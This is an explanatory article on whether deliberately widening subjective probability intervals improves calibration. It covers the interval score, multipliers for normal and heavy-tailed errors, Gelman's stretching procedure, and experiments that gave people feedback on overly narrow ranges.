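# Does deliberately widening your own subjective intervals improve calibration?

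## What a subjective interval is and how calibration is measured

A subjective interval is a range that a person gives for a quantity they do not know, together with how likely they think the range is to contain the true value. For example, somebody who has seen the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) campus once might say they are 90% sure that it had between 12,000 and 22,000 undergraduates in 2001. The stated level of this interval is 90%.

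Plans often rest on subjective intervals. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, describe a large American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales and used it to plan the capacity of a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not keep up with demand. Subjective intervals are usually too narrow, and those that people are 90% sure of often contain the true value only about half the time. A common piece of advice is therefore to deliberately widen the range beyond what feels natural. Judging that advice requires a way to assess intervals that considers more than how often they contain the true value.

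### Hits, misses and fractiles

UCSD had 17,505 undergraduates that year, so the range above is a hit. One hit shows very little, and so does one miss, since a person who is 90% sure should miss one time in ten. The useful figure is the hit rate, the share of a set of intervals that contain the true value. Calibration is how closely the hit rate over many questions matches the stated confidence level.

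When the hit rate falls below the stated level, the person is overprecise, meaning their intervals are too narrow for the confidence they claim. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, describe this as putting too much probability around a favoured answer. The opposite error is underconfidence. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, an early review, give the example of a person whose 80% statements come true 95% of the time.

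Measuring calibration takes a fair number of questions. On ten independent questions, a perfectly calibrated person giving 90% intervals gets exactly nine hits only about 39% of the time, and seven or fewer about 7% of the time. She would get five or fewer roughly once in 600 tries, so somebody who scores five is almost certainly overprecise, but somebody who scores eight may be fine. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that, with too few questions per training session, a trainer could easily tell a student that she is underconfident when she is overconfident. They had in mind 100 to 200 questions a session.

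Researchers usually define the ends of an interval by fractiles, values that the truth has a given chance of falling below. A 90% interval normally runs from the 5th fractile to the 95th, so the visitor to San Diego puts a 5% chance on fewer than 12,000 undergraduates and 5% on more than 22,000.

### Why a perfect hit rate is not enough

Dargnies and Hollard (2009), in *Incentives to learn calibration*, point out that if an experimenter offers a prize to anyone whose 90% intervals contain the true value nine times out of ten, a player can win it without knowing anything. On nine of the ten questions, the player gives a range so wide that it cannot miss, such as zero to a trillion for a number of undergraduates. On the last one, the player gives a tiny range that is sure to be wrong. The hit rate is exactly 90%, even though the player has learned nothing.

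Probabilities for single events can also be well calibrated without being informative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Lichtenstein and colleagues feared that training people for calibration alone would push them toward this strategy.

The trick ignores the width of the ranges. Anyone can get more hits by giving wider ranges, but a wider range tells the listener less. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with two estimates of what a house will sell for, one of $480,000 to $520,000 and one of $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $500,000, both are hits, but only the narrow one helps in deciding what to bid. They suspect that many people would still prefer the narrow estimate if the house sold for $525,000, just outside its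 range.

The interval score puts both considerations into one number. For an interval from L to U it is

(U − L) + (2/a) × (the distance by which the truth falls outside the interval),

where a is 1 minus the stated level. Lower is better. A hit costs only its width. For a 90% interval a is 0.1, so each unit of distance missed costs 20 units of width.

The enrolment question shows how the score trades width against misses, with lower scores being better. The visitor's range of 12,000 to 22,000 contains 17,505, so its score is its width, 10,000. A second person's range of 15,000 to 17,000 is only 2,000 wide but misses by 505, so it scores 2,000 plus 20 times 505, or 12,100, slightly worse than the wider range. For the house, the narrow estimate scores better. If both estimates are treated as 90% intervals and the sale price is $525,000, the wide one scores 600,000 and the narrow one 40,000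 plus 20 times 5,000, or 140,000. The narrow estimate is far ahead even though it missed, in line with the intuition that McKenzie and colleagues describe. It would stay ahead up to a sale price of $548,000.

With the multiplier 2/a, people get the lowest average score by reporting the range they believe. Suppose the visitor considers raising the top of the range by one student. That adds one point to the score for certain, and removes 20 points if the truth lies higher still. The change therefore lowers the average score only if the chance of the truth lying higher is more than 1 in 20. The best top is the point with exactly a 5% chance above it, which is the visitor's own 95th fractile, and the same reasoning puts the bottom at the 5th. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*, and Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*,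 recommend the interval score for Covid-19 forecasts partly for this reason.

Paying people according to the interval score would make reporting honest intervals their best strategy, at least if they care only about their average winnings. Dargnies and Hollard thought no payment rule could do this, which seems too pessimistic.

A low score and a hit rate close to the stated level do not always go together. Bracher and colleagues scored two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead forecasts of American flu activity during the 2016/2017 season. The models' 80% intervals were about equally wide. SARIMA's contained the truth 88% of the time and KCDE's contained it every time, so both were underconfident, but SARIMA was better calibrated at that level. However, the score penalized SARIMA's misses heavily, and KCDE did better on a version of the score that averages over many stated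 levels, at 0.25 percentage points against 0.35.

Some analysts score calibration and informativeness separately and combine them only at the end. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's method gives each expert a calibration score between 0 and 1, based on test questions with known answers, and an information score that rises as the expert's fractiles move closer together, whatever the true answers are. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes an application to fish in Lake Erie. Of the eleven experts, the one with the most informative answers on the test questions had a calibration score of about 0.006. The expert with the best calibration score, 0.76, ranked near the middle for information. Cooke's method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and because calibration scores vary far more than information scores,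 calibration mostly determines the weight.

### How well people do

It is an old and very robust finding that people's subjective intervals contain the truth less often than they should. Soll and colleagues write that 90% intervals contain it as little as half the time, and McKenzie and colleagues give a typical range of 30% to 60%. More extreme intervals fare no better. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people often gave their 1st and 99th fractiles, and 20% to 50% of true values fell outside them instead of the expected 2%.

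Having the relevant data does not necessarily help. A 1973 experiment in that review asked 31 people about 14 quantities and gave them extensive historical figures for each. For a question about the consumer price index in December 1970, for example, they saw every quarterly value since 1962. Still, 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% intervals. On 11 of the 14 questions, an interval from the lowest to the highest historical value would have contained the true value.

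The error depends on the stated level. Dargnies and Hollard asked 34 people in Paris, mostly students, for 10%, 50% and 90% intervals on ten questions each. On average, the 90% intervals contained the true answer 4.8 times out of ten and the 50% intervals 3.3 times, so both were too narrow. The 10% intervals contained it twice out of ten instead of once, so they were too wide, and widening them further would have made their calibration worse. The participants guessed that about eight of their ten 90% intervals had contained the answer, so they suspected a problem but badly underestimated it.

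Soll and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They asked people about things that vary in the world, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. A good answer has to allow for both the variation among workers' commutes and the respondent's limited knowledge of those commutes. People's answers were spread out about as much as real commutes are, with too little added for their own ignorance. They were aware of that ignorance but did not know how much to widen their answers to account for it.

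### What expertise changes

Experts are usually overconfident too. McKenzie and colleagues cite professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management whose 90% and 95% intervals contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time, and foreign exchange specialists who did no better than amateurs. Auditors judging account balances are one exception. Their 98% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time, but the experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so it is hard to attribute the result to their expertise.

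Those studies rarely compared experts with novices directly, so in 2002 McKenzie and colleagues put 40 questions to 92 UCSD students and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half the questions concerned UCSD, including the one about enrolment, and half concerned the IT industry, so each group had expertise in one half but not the other. The researchers asked for 90% intervals and told everyone to expect about four misses.

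On questions with a percentage for an answer, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The midpoints of the experts' intervals were closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate, but their intervals were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects roughly cancelled. For example, an expert whose midpoint is half as far from the truth as a novice's, and whose interval is half as wide, will hit exactly as often as the novice. The expert's interval score will be twice as good, though, because the width and the distance missed are both halved. Experts could have hit more often with intervals as wide as the novices', but they used their knowledge to be more precise instead.

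Questions about quantities, such as IBM's revenue, gave slightly different results. Experts' estimates were again closer to the truth, but their ranges were no narrower than the novices' and contained the true answer 43% of the time, compared with 36% for the novices. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this happened because the numbers were so large. The true answers to the IT questions averaged over 27 billion, and the students may not have widened their ranges enough. The researchers regard these results as the exception, which is a reasonable guess.

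Other people do not expect this pattern. When the same researchers described the task to another 136 UCSD students, the students predicted that on the percentage questions novices would hit 48% of the time, which was close, and experts 75%. They correctly guessed that experts would give narrower and better-centred ranges. Someone who consults an expert can therefore reasonably expect a more useful range than a novice would give, but should not take "90% sure" at face value from either.

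### What "widening" can mean

The advice to widen covers several procedures. In the simplest, a person decides to give a wider range next time, or an instructor urges them to. The decision analysts Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa pleaded with students to widen their ranges. The person still has to judge how much wider to go, which people in experiments by Soll and colleagues found hard.

An analyst can also widen a range after an expert has given it, by multiplying its width. With a multiplier of 1.5, the visitor's 12,000 to 22,000 becomes 9,500 to 24,500 around the same midpoint. The expert doesn't have to feel any less sure for this to work. However, a single multiplier widens the ranges that were already wide enough along with those that were too narrow.

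Changing the question can also produce wider intervals without asking people to widen them. An interviewer might ask for the low end and the high end separately, which makes people search their memory twice. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite earlier work in which this slightly reduced overconfidence. A more thorough change, called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), is to have people spread 100% probability over bins that cover every possible outcome. The interviewer then computes an interval from the bins.

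The evidence differs between these procedures, and a success for one is weak support for another. Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023), in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision in the elicitation*, compared several remedies in two experiments with general knowledge questions. Prompts to think again, by imagining bets or reasons why the first estimate might be wrong, did little. Multiplying the range and then asking for new probabilities over it did better, though this mixes arithmetic with a new question. The evidence on spreading probability over bins is more disputed. Soll and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which it produced better-calibrated intervals than asking for a single range, but Hu and Simmons found in ten studies of their own that asking people for a full distribution of their beliefs usually made them more overconfident.

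## What multiplying an interval does to its hit rate and score

Widening an interval never turns a hit into a miss, so a multiplier above 1 can raise the hit rate but cannot lower it. Choosing the multiplier is harder. Someone whose 90% intervals contain the true value half the time needs a larger one than someone whose intervals contain it 75% of the time. If the person's errors (the distances from the middle of each interval to the true value) follow a known distribution, simple arithmetic gives the exact multiplier.

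### The multiplier for normal errors

Suppose the midpoints of the intervals are right on average and their errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures how spread out the errors are. Half of them fall within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre, 75% within 1.15 and 90% within 1.645.

A person whose intervals hit half the time is therefore giving ranges that reach 0.674 standard deviations either side of the middle, whatever confidence they attach to them. To hit 90% of the time, the ranges must reach 1.645. Dividing one by the other gives a multiplier of 2.44. In general,

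multiplier = z(stated level) ÷ z(observed hit rate),

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations either side of the centre that takes in a share p of the errors. The standard deviation itself cancels out, so nobody needs to know it.

Someone who hits 75% and wants 90% needs to widen their intervals by a factor of 1.645 ÷ 1.15, or 1.43. Someone whose 50% intervals hit a third of the time needs a factor of 0.674 ÷ 0.431, or about 1.56. McKenzie and colleagues give hit rates of 30% to 60% as typical of 90% intervals, and the multiplier for those rates falls from 4.3 to 2.0. Widening the San Diego visitor's range of 12,000 to 22,000 students by a factor of 2.44 gives 4,800 to 29,200.

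The same people can need different multipliers at different stated levels. For the Paris experiment by Dargnies and Hollard, the formula gives multipliers of about 2.6 for the 90% intervals, 1.6 for the 50% intervals and 0.5 for the 10% intervals, so the 10% intervals should have been about half as wide.

All of this assumes that people give wider intervals on questions where they are likely to be further off, which they do fairly well. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) found an average correlation of 0.76 between the width of people's 95% intervals and the size of their errors across 42 general knowledge questions, with both on a logarithmic scale. A multiplier keeps that information because it doesn't change the intervals' relative widths.

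### The effect on the interval score

For a 90% interval, the interval score is the width plus 20 times the distance missed, and lower is better. Under the bell curve, a range that reaches h standard deviations either side of a correct centre has an average score of

2h + 40 × [φ(h) − h × Q(h)],

in units of the standard deviation. Here φ(h) is the height of the bell curve at h, and Q(h) is the chance of an error above h. The term in square brackets is the average distance by which the truth overshoots one end, counting hits as zero. There are two ends and each unit of distance costs 20, which makes 40.

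For the person who hits half the time, the width is 1.35 and the average penalty for misses is 5.97, for a total score of 7.3. Multiplying the interval by 2.44 raises the width to 3.29 but cuts the penalty to 0.84, so the total falls to 4.1. Most of the original score came from misses, so widening the interval removed more in penalties than it added in width.

The table gives average scores for three people, with the hit rate after widening in brackets.

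| Hit rate of the person's 90% intervals | Score as given | Score with a multiplier of 1.5 | Score with a multiplier of 2.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.3 | 5.3 (69%) | 4.1 (90%) |
| 75% | 4.8 | 4.1 (92%) | 5.6 (99.5%) |
| 90% | 4.1 | 5.0 (99%) | 8.0 (over 99.9%) |

A person who already hits 75% would do well to multiply their intervals by 1.43. Multiplying by 2.44 worsens their score from 4.8 to 5.6, because their intervals now miss only once in 200 questions but are far wider than they needed to be. Any multiplier up to about 2.0 would have helped this person, and anything larger hurts. Someone who was already calibrated roughly doubles their score by applying 2.44, and ends up worse off than a person who hits half the time and makes no adjustment.

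A multiplier of 1.5 is a safer choice when the hit rate is unknown. It lowers the score by 2.0 for someone who hits 50% and raises it by only 0.9 for someone already calibrated.

The lowest score in the table goes with a hit rate of 90% because the trade-off that settled the best top for the visitor's enrolment range applies here to both ends at once. Pushing both ends outward together therefore improves the score only while the person misses more than 10% of the time. This holds even without a bell curve or a correct centre. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) gives a general proof that the best interval leaves equal chances of a miss on each side, so ten misses in a hundred that all fall on one side are still a sign that the interval isn't the best one.

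Making a calibrated interval too narrow or too wide by the same factor worsens its score by about the same amount. For a 90% interval, halving the width raises the score from 4.1 to 6.3, and doubling it raises the score to 6.6.

### Heavy tails

The figure of 2.44 depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare, but people do sometimes make them. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case that is also a symmetrical hump but has heavy tails, meaning that far more of its errors fall a long way from the centre. With Cauchy errors, going from a 50% hit rate to 90% takes a multiplier of 6.3, and multiplying by 2.44 raises the hit rate only to 75%.

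The shape of the error distribution matters much less near its middle. Raising the hit rate from a third to a half takes a multiplier of 1.7 for Cauchy errors and 1.56 for normal ones. Someone who wants better 50% intervals can therefore mostly ignore the tails, but they matter for 90% or 95% intervals.

Scientists' own error bars suggest which shape is realistic. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) collected 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. He checked how far pairs of measurements of the same quantity differed, relative to their reported uncertainties. If errors were normal, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. In medical research 2% of pairs did, and in the comparisons between laboratories 12% did. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample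 as 139,352 ± 0.82 units, when the correct value was about 31.

The distributions that fitted Bailey's data best lie between the normal and the Cauchy. For most of the fields, the parameter that controls the tails was 2 to 3. At those values, raising an interval's hit rate from 50% to 90% requires multiplying its width by about 3.6 or 3.1, respectively. The data came from careful professionals who had checked their results before publishing them, so it would be surprising if the errors of people guessing at general knowledge questions had lighter tails.

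People's errors seem to have much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The 43 people who gave Yaniv and Foster 95% intervals had an average hit rate of 43%. For that hit rate, the normal formula gives a multiplier of about 3.5, and the Cauchy version gives about 16. Yaniv and Foster calculated the multiplier that would have brought each person's hit rate to 95%. The median was 17, the lowest was 5, and half of the people needed between 11 and 25. In 5.5% of the answers, the truth lay more than ten interval widths from the middle of the interval.

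These figures are noisy because a 95% hit rate on 42 questions takes 40 hits, so each person's multiplier depends on one of their worst misses. Still, even the best of the 43 people needed a larger multiplier than the normal formula gives for the average hit rate.

Multipliers of this size make the interval too wide to be useful. Yaniv and Foster give the example of somebody who guesses that the United States has 200 to 260 million people. Multiplying the width by 5 gives 80 to 380 million, and multiplying by 17 gives a range that starts well below zero and ends at 740 million. Yaniv and Foster showed such figures to students, who often objected that the estimates would be worthless. The students have a point, since most of the extra width is there to catch a few enormous misses. Someone in this position might be better off keeping the original range and claiming less confidence in it, such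 as 40%.

### Misplaced centres

Stretching also works badly when the middle of the interval is consistently in the wrong place. Suppose a person's guesses always run one standard deviation too high. To contain the truth 90% of the time, the range has to reach about 2.29 standard deviations either side instead of 1.645, and the average score is 5.5. If the person first moves the whole range down by one standard deviation, the narrower range is enough and the score improves to 4.1. This bias can be detected from the misses, because the truth almost always falls below the range.

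In *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) estimate three numbers for each expert from their past answers. One moves the median, and the other two stretch the lower and upper parts of the range separately. They tried this on data from a study of the danger that space debris poses to crewed spaceflight. One expert had given 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of radar-tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years. The true count fell below the expert's range in 12 years and above it in 6, for a total of 18 misses, when a calibrated expert would expect two or three. The expert's medians climbed steadily from 242 to 680, while the real counts jumped between 12 and 823.

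Clemen and Lichtendahl estimated that this expert's medians were about 2.5 times too high. After that correction, the lower part of the range needed to be about twice as long and the upper part nearly eight times as long. For the following year, the expert gave fractiles of 572, 712 and 865, and the model adjusted these to 2, 335 and 1,490.

The corrected range is about five times as wide as the original. Multiplying the original width by five without moving the centre would have given a similar range, from just below zero to about 1,460. Moving the centre mainly affected the best guess here, which dropped by more than half. With a smaller multiplier, it would have mattered more for the ends of the range too.

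Widening an interval can also push its lower end below zero, even when the quantity cannot be negative. The San Diego visitor's range has a midpoint of 17,000 and extends 5,000 either side, so any multiplier above 3.4 does this. The usual solution is to widen the range on a logarithmic scale, multiplying and dividing instead of adding and subtracting. The centre becomes the square root of 12,000 times 22,000, about 16,250, and each end is a factor of 1.354 away from it. A multiplier of 2.44 raises that factor to the power 2.44, giving 2.09 and a new range of about 7,800 to 34,000. The lower end stays above zero whatever the multiplier, and the range extends further above the centre than below it, which suits a quantity that can be further off on the high side.

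### Estimating the multiplier

The formula treats the hit rate as known, but an analyst has to estimate it from test questions. If someone gets ten hits in 20 questions, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so their true hit rate could easily be 39% or 61%, which would make the right multiplier 3.2 or 1.9. A 95% margin of error allows multipliers from about 1.5 to 4.6. With 50 hits in 100 questions, that range narrows to between 2.0 and 3.1.

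Pooling many people's answers gives a steadier average, but that average may fit few of them. If half of a group hits 25% of the time and the other half 75%, the group's hit rate is 50%. If everyone then multiplies their intervals by 2.44, the first half reaches only 56% and the second half overshoots to 99.5%. The group hits 78% of the time, not the 90% given by the formula. Mixing people like this is one way pooled errors can have heavy tails even if each person's own errors are normal.

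Clemen and Lichtendahl compromise by starting each expert's multipliers from the group's pattern and adjusting them as the expert's own record builds up. For a new expert with no track record, the data from the seven experts in the debris study implied a multiplier of about 1.8 for the lower part of the range and 5.1 for the upper part. But the multipliers varied widely between experts, and the model left a 20% chance that the new expert's lower part needed no widening.

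An analyst with a record of past answers can also calculate the multiplier directly from the errors, without assuming a bell curve, using a method called conformal prediction. For 90% intervals and 20 past questions, the analyst divides each error by the width of its interval, sorts the 20 results, and takes the 19th smallest. If that is 1.6, each new interval should extend 1.6 times its original width on either side of the best guess, so the multiplier is 3.2.

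Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, applied this method to eleven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked for estimates and 95% intervals on 400 questions, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and settings. Under the normal formula, raising those two hit rates to 95% would take multipliers of about 17 and 3.4, so no single multiplier could have worked for all the models. For each combination of model, setting and question set, they therefore computed a separate multiplier from 30% of the answers. On the remaining answers, the hit rate came close to 95% in most cases.

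Each batch held about 30 answers. With that few answers and a 95% target, the method gets the hit rate right by widening every interval enough to have caught the largest error so far, which can make the intervals very wide.

The method also assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones. When people choose between two answers and say how sure they are, they tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, suspect that people expect a certain level of difficulty and don't adjust enough when the questions are harder or easier than that. A correction learned on hard questions would then make the same people's confidence on easy questions less accurate.

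Kadane and Fischhoff also prove that a rule based only on the stated number, such as "whenever this person claims 90%, read it as 50%", can't change anything if the person's numbers obey the laws of probability before and after the correction. Suppose the person divides the possibilities into ten outcomes and gives each a 10% chance. The rule must treat all ten alike, and the corrected chances must still add up to 100%, so each stays at 10%. Any nine of the outcomes together therefore still have a 90% chance, so the rule can't turn 90% into 50%.

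This result does not apply to stretching an interval, because stretching lowers the probability of the original range and raises the probability of everything outside it. This is a good reason to correct the interval's endpoints rather than its stated confidence level.

### Gelman's procedure

People without an analyst or a test record have to choose a multiplier themselves. In December 2025 the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a way to do this. He had long puzzled over a remark by Alpert and Raiffa, whose students' 50% intervals missed twice as often as they hit. Alpert and Raiffa thought it was no use simply telling people to widen their ranges, because the error varied so much between questions and between people. Gelman added that people who know their intervals tend to be too narrow may already have widened them, so widening them again may go too far.

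Someone whose natural 90% intervals hit half the time may learn to widen them until they hit 75%, but still believe their hit rate is 50%. If they then multiply the widened intervals by 2.44, their score rises from 4.8 to 5.6, which is worse, as the table above shows.

Gelman's solution is to make a guess and put reasonable bounds around it, without thinking hard about how often such bounds hold, and only then widen the interval. He assumes that this naive interval has the one-in-three hit rate of Alpert and Raiffa's students, and multiplies it by 1.5 (rounded from 1.56) to get a 50% interval. For a 95% interval, he multiplies the 50% interval by 3. If the quantity must be positive, he does all of this on a logarithmic scale.

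Gelman tried this stretch on the number of passing yards that the American football quarterback Tom Brady gained in his career. At 300 yards a game, 16 games a year and 20 years, the total would be 96,000, which he thought was high. He settled on a naive range of 20,000 to 100,000 yards. On a logarithmic scale, the centre of that range is about 45,000 and each end is a factor of 2.25 away. Raising 2.25 to the power 1.5 gives 3.4, so the stretched range was 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the naive range, so the stretch added about 57,000 yards of width without turning a miss into a hit.

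Gelman noted that this was only one example, and he still liked the method. A single hit is weak evidence against the method, since a naive interval should hit one time in three even if he is right about the average person. How he chose his bounds is a bigger concern. He took 96,000 as an upper bound because it assumed a very good career, and he found it hard to imagine a figure below 20,000. Those sound like the ends of a 90% interval, but the one-in-three hit rate comes from people who were trying to give a 50% interval. Tripling his 50% interval to get a 95% interval, as the method prescribes, would give a range from about 1,200 yards to 1.7 million, which is more than 5,000 yards a game.

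The multiplier therefore only makes sense if the person produces the naive interval in the same way as the people whose hit rate it was based on. That may be difficult for anyone who knows the interval will be stretched. The same problem can arise when somebody else does the stretching. Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 warning that an expert who suspects an analyst of tempering his judgments may end up with the analyst on "the escalator to perdition". The expert might narrow his ranges to offset the expected stretch, and the analyst might then stretch them further. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong answer to this, though they believe most experts would rather be calibrated.

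Gelman sent his idea to the psychologist Jon Baron, who replied that the problem was psychological and that no mathematical fix would work consistently, though he thought some psychological manipulations might help a lot. Baron said he did not know this literature very well, and he seems to be half right. A fixed multiplier such as 1.5 or 2.44 will suit some people and questions and hurt others. But the purely mathematical correction that Hobor and colleagues used did work for most of their models, because they had a record of each model's answers to similar questions. The support for psychological methods is also mixed. Ferretti and colleagues tried prompts to think again, which did little.

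## Experiments that told people their intervals were too narrow

The most direct psychological remedy is to tell people that their ranges are too narrow and ask for wider ones. Alpert and Raiffa tried this on their students and described the results in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, written in 1969 but not published until 1982. Lichtenstein and colleagues, reviewing the field in 1976, thought it was the most cited rough draft on decision making.

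### Alpert and Raiffa's students

The students were taking Harvard Business School courses and knew the basics of decision analysis. For each unknown quantity, they gave five fractiles: the 25th, 50th and 75th, and two extreme values. Each answer therefore contained a 50% range inside a much wider one.

In a first experiment, Alpert and Raiffa asked four groups of students for extreme low and high values, with a different description for each group. The first group gave their 1st and 99th fractiles, and 46% of the true values fell outside them instead of the expected 2%. The second gave their 0.1th and 99.9th fractiles, which should lie about a third further from the centre if errors follow a bell curve, but 40% of the true values fell outside instead of 0.2%. The third gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, and 47% fell outside. The fourth gave values that would be "astonishingly"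 low or high, and 38% fell outside.

The wording hardly mattered, which suggests that the students had one notion of a very wide range and gave it each time. The middle fractiles were off as well. For a few students' answers about proportions, Alpert and Raiffa fitted a smooth curve to the three middle fractiles and read the extreme values off it. These values were no better than the students' own.

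Alpert and Raiffa then tested three more groups. Each student gave fractiles for ten quantities and received a long report explaining the results, along with a plea that Soll and colleagues quote: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles! Be honest with yourselves!" Alpert and Raiffa also told the students to admit what they didn't know. The students then answered ten new questions.

Two of the groups came entirely from the Business School. Their 98% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time before the feedback and 77% afterwards, and their 50% ranges went from 33% to 44%. The third group was taking a decision analysis course for students from other departments. Its 98% ranges went from 79% to 91% and its 50% ranges from 36% to 43%. All three groups improved at both levels, but their ranges still contained the truth less often than stated.

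By the normal formula for multipliers, the Business School students widened their 98% ranges by a factor of about 1.4, far short of the 2.7 they needed. They also widened their 50% ranges by about 1.4, close to the 1.6 they needed, even though the plea was about the extreme fractiles. These estimates assume that the students' errors followed a bell curve and that the second set of questions was as hard as the first.

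The improvement was still worthwhile when measured by the interval score, which for a 98% interval is the width plus 100 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value. Lower scores are better, and under the same assumptions the students' average fell from about 23 standard deviations to 14, compared with about 5 for a perfectly calibrated person. However, all three groups received the feedback, so there was no control group, and an easier second set of questions could explain some of the improvement.

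Alpert and Raiffa did not think a general instruction to widen ranges would be enough. The passage Gelman quotes in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) concerns the 50% ranges, and Alpert and Raiffa's results show why they worried. Two of the questions were about the students themselves, such as how many of them preferred bourbon to Scotch. On those two, the 50% ranges contained the truth 58% of the time, so they were slightly too wide, while the truth still fell outside the extreme values 17% of the time. Widening every range on these questions would have improved the outer ranges but made the inner ones worse.

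The psychologist Gordon Pitz found a similar spread in 1974, using ranges that should contain the truth a third of the time. People's ranges contained it 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings, and 47% for the ages of famous people. Pitz had chosen these topics because he expected people to know least about the first and most about the last. Telling his participants to widen all their ranges would have made their calibration on ages worse.

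### Instructions without feedback

Alpert and Raiffa gave their students an explanation, the students' own results and a plea all at once, so it is hard to say which of them helped. People who were given only words, and not their own results, improved much less, if at all.

People may give poor answers because they don't understand what a probability is supposed to mean. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (1981) with 71 people and 200 two-choice questions, such as whether the spleen filters blood or lymph. People chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. About half of them read brief instructions. The others read three pages that defined calibration, compared a well-calibrated person to a thermometer, and described the records of two imaginary people. One was perfectly calibrated, and the other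 was right only 80% of the time when he claimed to be certain.

The long instructions made no detectable difference. People who read them were overconfident by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the others, and all but five of the 71 were overconfident to some degree. However, the instructions explained the scale with examples of both overconfidence and underconfidence, and did not urge people in one direction.

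Warnings have not worked well either. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) reported eight experiments in which people made judgments from several cues. They were almost uniformly overconfident, even when the experimenters had warned them that the task was difficult.

The clearest failure for intervals came from asking people to check them. In 1974 Hession and McCarthy asked 37 graduate students for fractiles on 55 quantities, and urged them to make sure that the range from the 25th fractile to the 75th captured half of the probability. The researchers later learned from talking to the students that most of those who had done this check had narrowed their ranges. Only 25% of the true values fell inside the 50% ranges, and 47% fell outside the 98% ranges. Alpert and Raiffa's students had done a little better on the 50% ranges before any training. That comparison is only suggestive,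 because the students and questions were different, but it makes sense, since Hession and McCarthy's students thought their ranges were too wide and the instruction gave them a reason to act on that belief.

One explanation, which Lichtenstein and colleagues take from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is that people start from their best guess and don't move far enough outward from it. If so, someone who rechecks a range is likely to start from the same guess again. An instruction that doesn't say where to start or how far to move does not change this habit.

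### Feedback on people's own answers

People who see their own results usually improve. In 1973 Schaefer and Borcherding had 22 students estimate 18 proportions in each of four sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. The students' 98% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time on the first day and 88% on the fourth. Their 50% ranges contained it 23% of the time on the first day and 38% on the fourth.

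The students also answered in a second way, by describing an imaginary survey that would be as informative as their own knowledge. A student who felt as if they had asked 20 people and heard "yes" from 12 would give those two numbers, and the researchers calculated the ranges from them. The students found this very hard, and on the first day their 98% ranges contained the truth only half the time. By the fourth day, their 98% ranges contained it 94% of the time and their 50% ranges 48% of the time. This is about as well calibrated as any group in the 1976 review was after training.

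Pickhardt and Wallace got smaller improvements in 1974. A group of 18 people did five sessions and a group of 30 did six, with feedback after each session. The share of true values that fell inside people's 98% ranges rose from 68% to 80% in the first group and from 54% to 76% in the second. Their 50% ranges ended up containing 49% and 45% of the true values, which is close to calibrated. In a separate comparison, neither rewarding people with course credit nor showing them a score designed to encourage honest answers changed the number of misses.

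People seem to get most of the benefit from the first round of feedback. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people feedback over 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, and nearly all the improvement came right after the first round. A shorter version with three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the people used probabilities well on some tasks before any training, so a general instruction to be less sure would have been wrong for them.

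Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, ran a more controlled test with 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students in Adelaide. Everyone gave 80% intervals for 30 general knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then split them into two groups with similar hit rates and sent each person in one group a document that explained overconfidence, plotted their intervals against the true answers, showed how they compared with the other participants, and advised them to use what they had learned to give wider ranges.

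On 20 new general knowledge questions, the hit rate of the group with feedback rose from 42% to 59%, while the other group's did not change reliably. On 20 questions about petroleum engineering, the group with feedback had a hit rate of 50%, no different from the other group's. The students with feedback had apparently learned to widen their ranges for trivia but widened them much less in their own subject, where a company would want them to. The researchers suspect that the students didn't recognize the second task as the same kind of problem.

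Two details weaken the comparison. The researchers moved two people who had failed a short quiz on the document into the untrained group, judging that they had not read it. Also, 31 of the 54 participants had already taken a course that taught calibration, but the training had not lasted, since both groups were far below 80% at the start.

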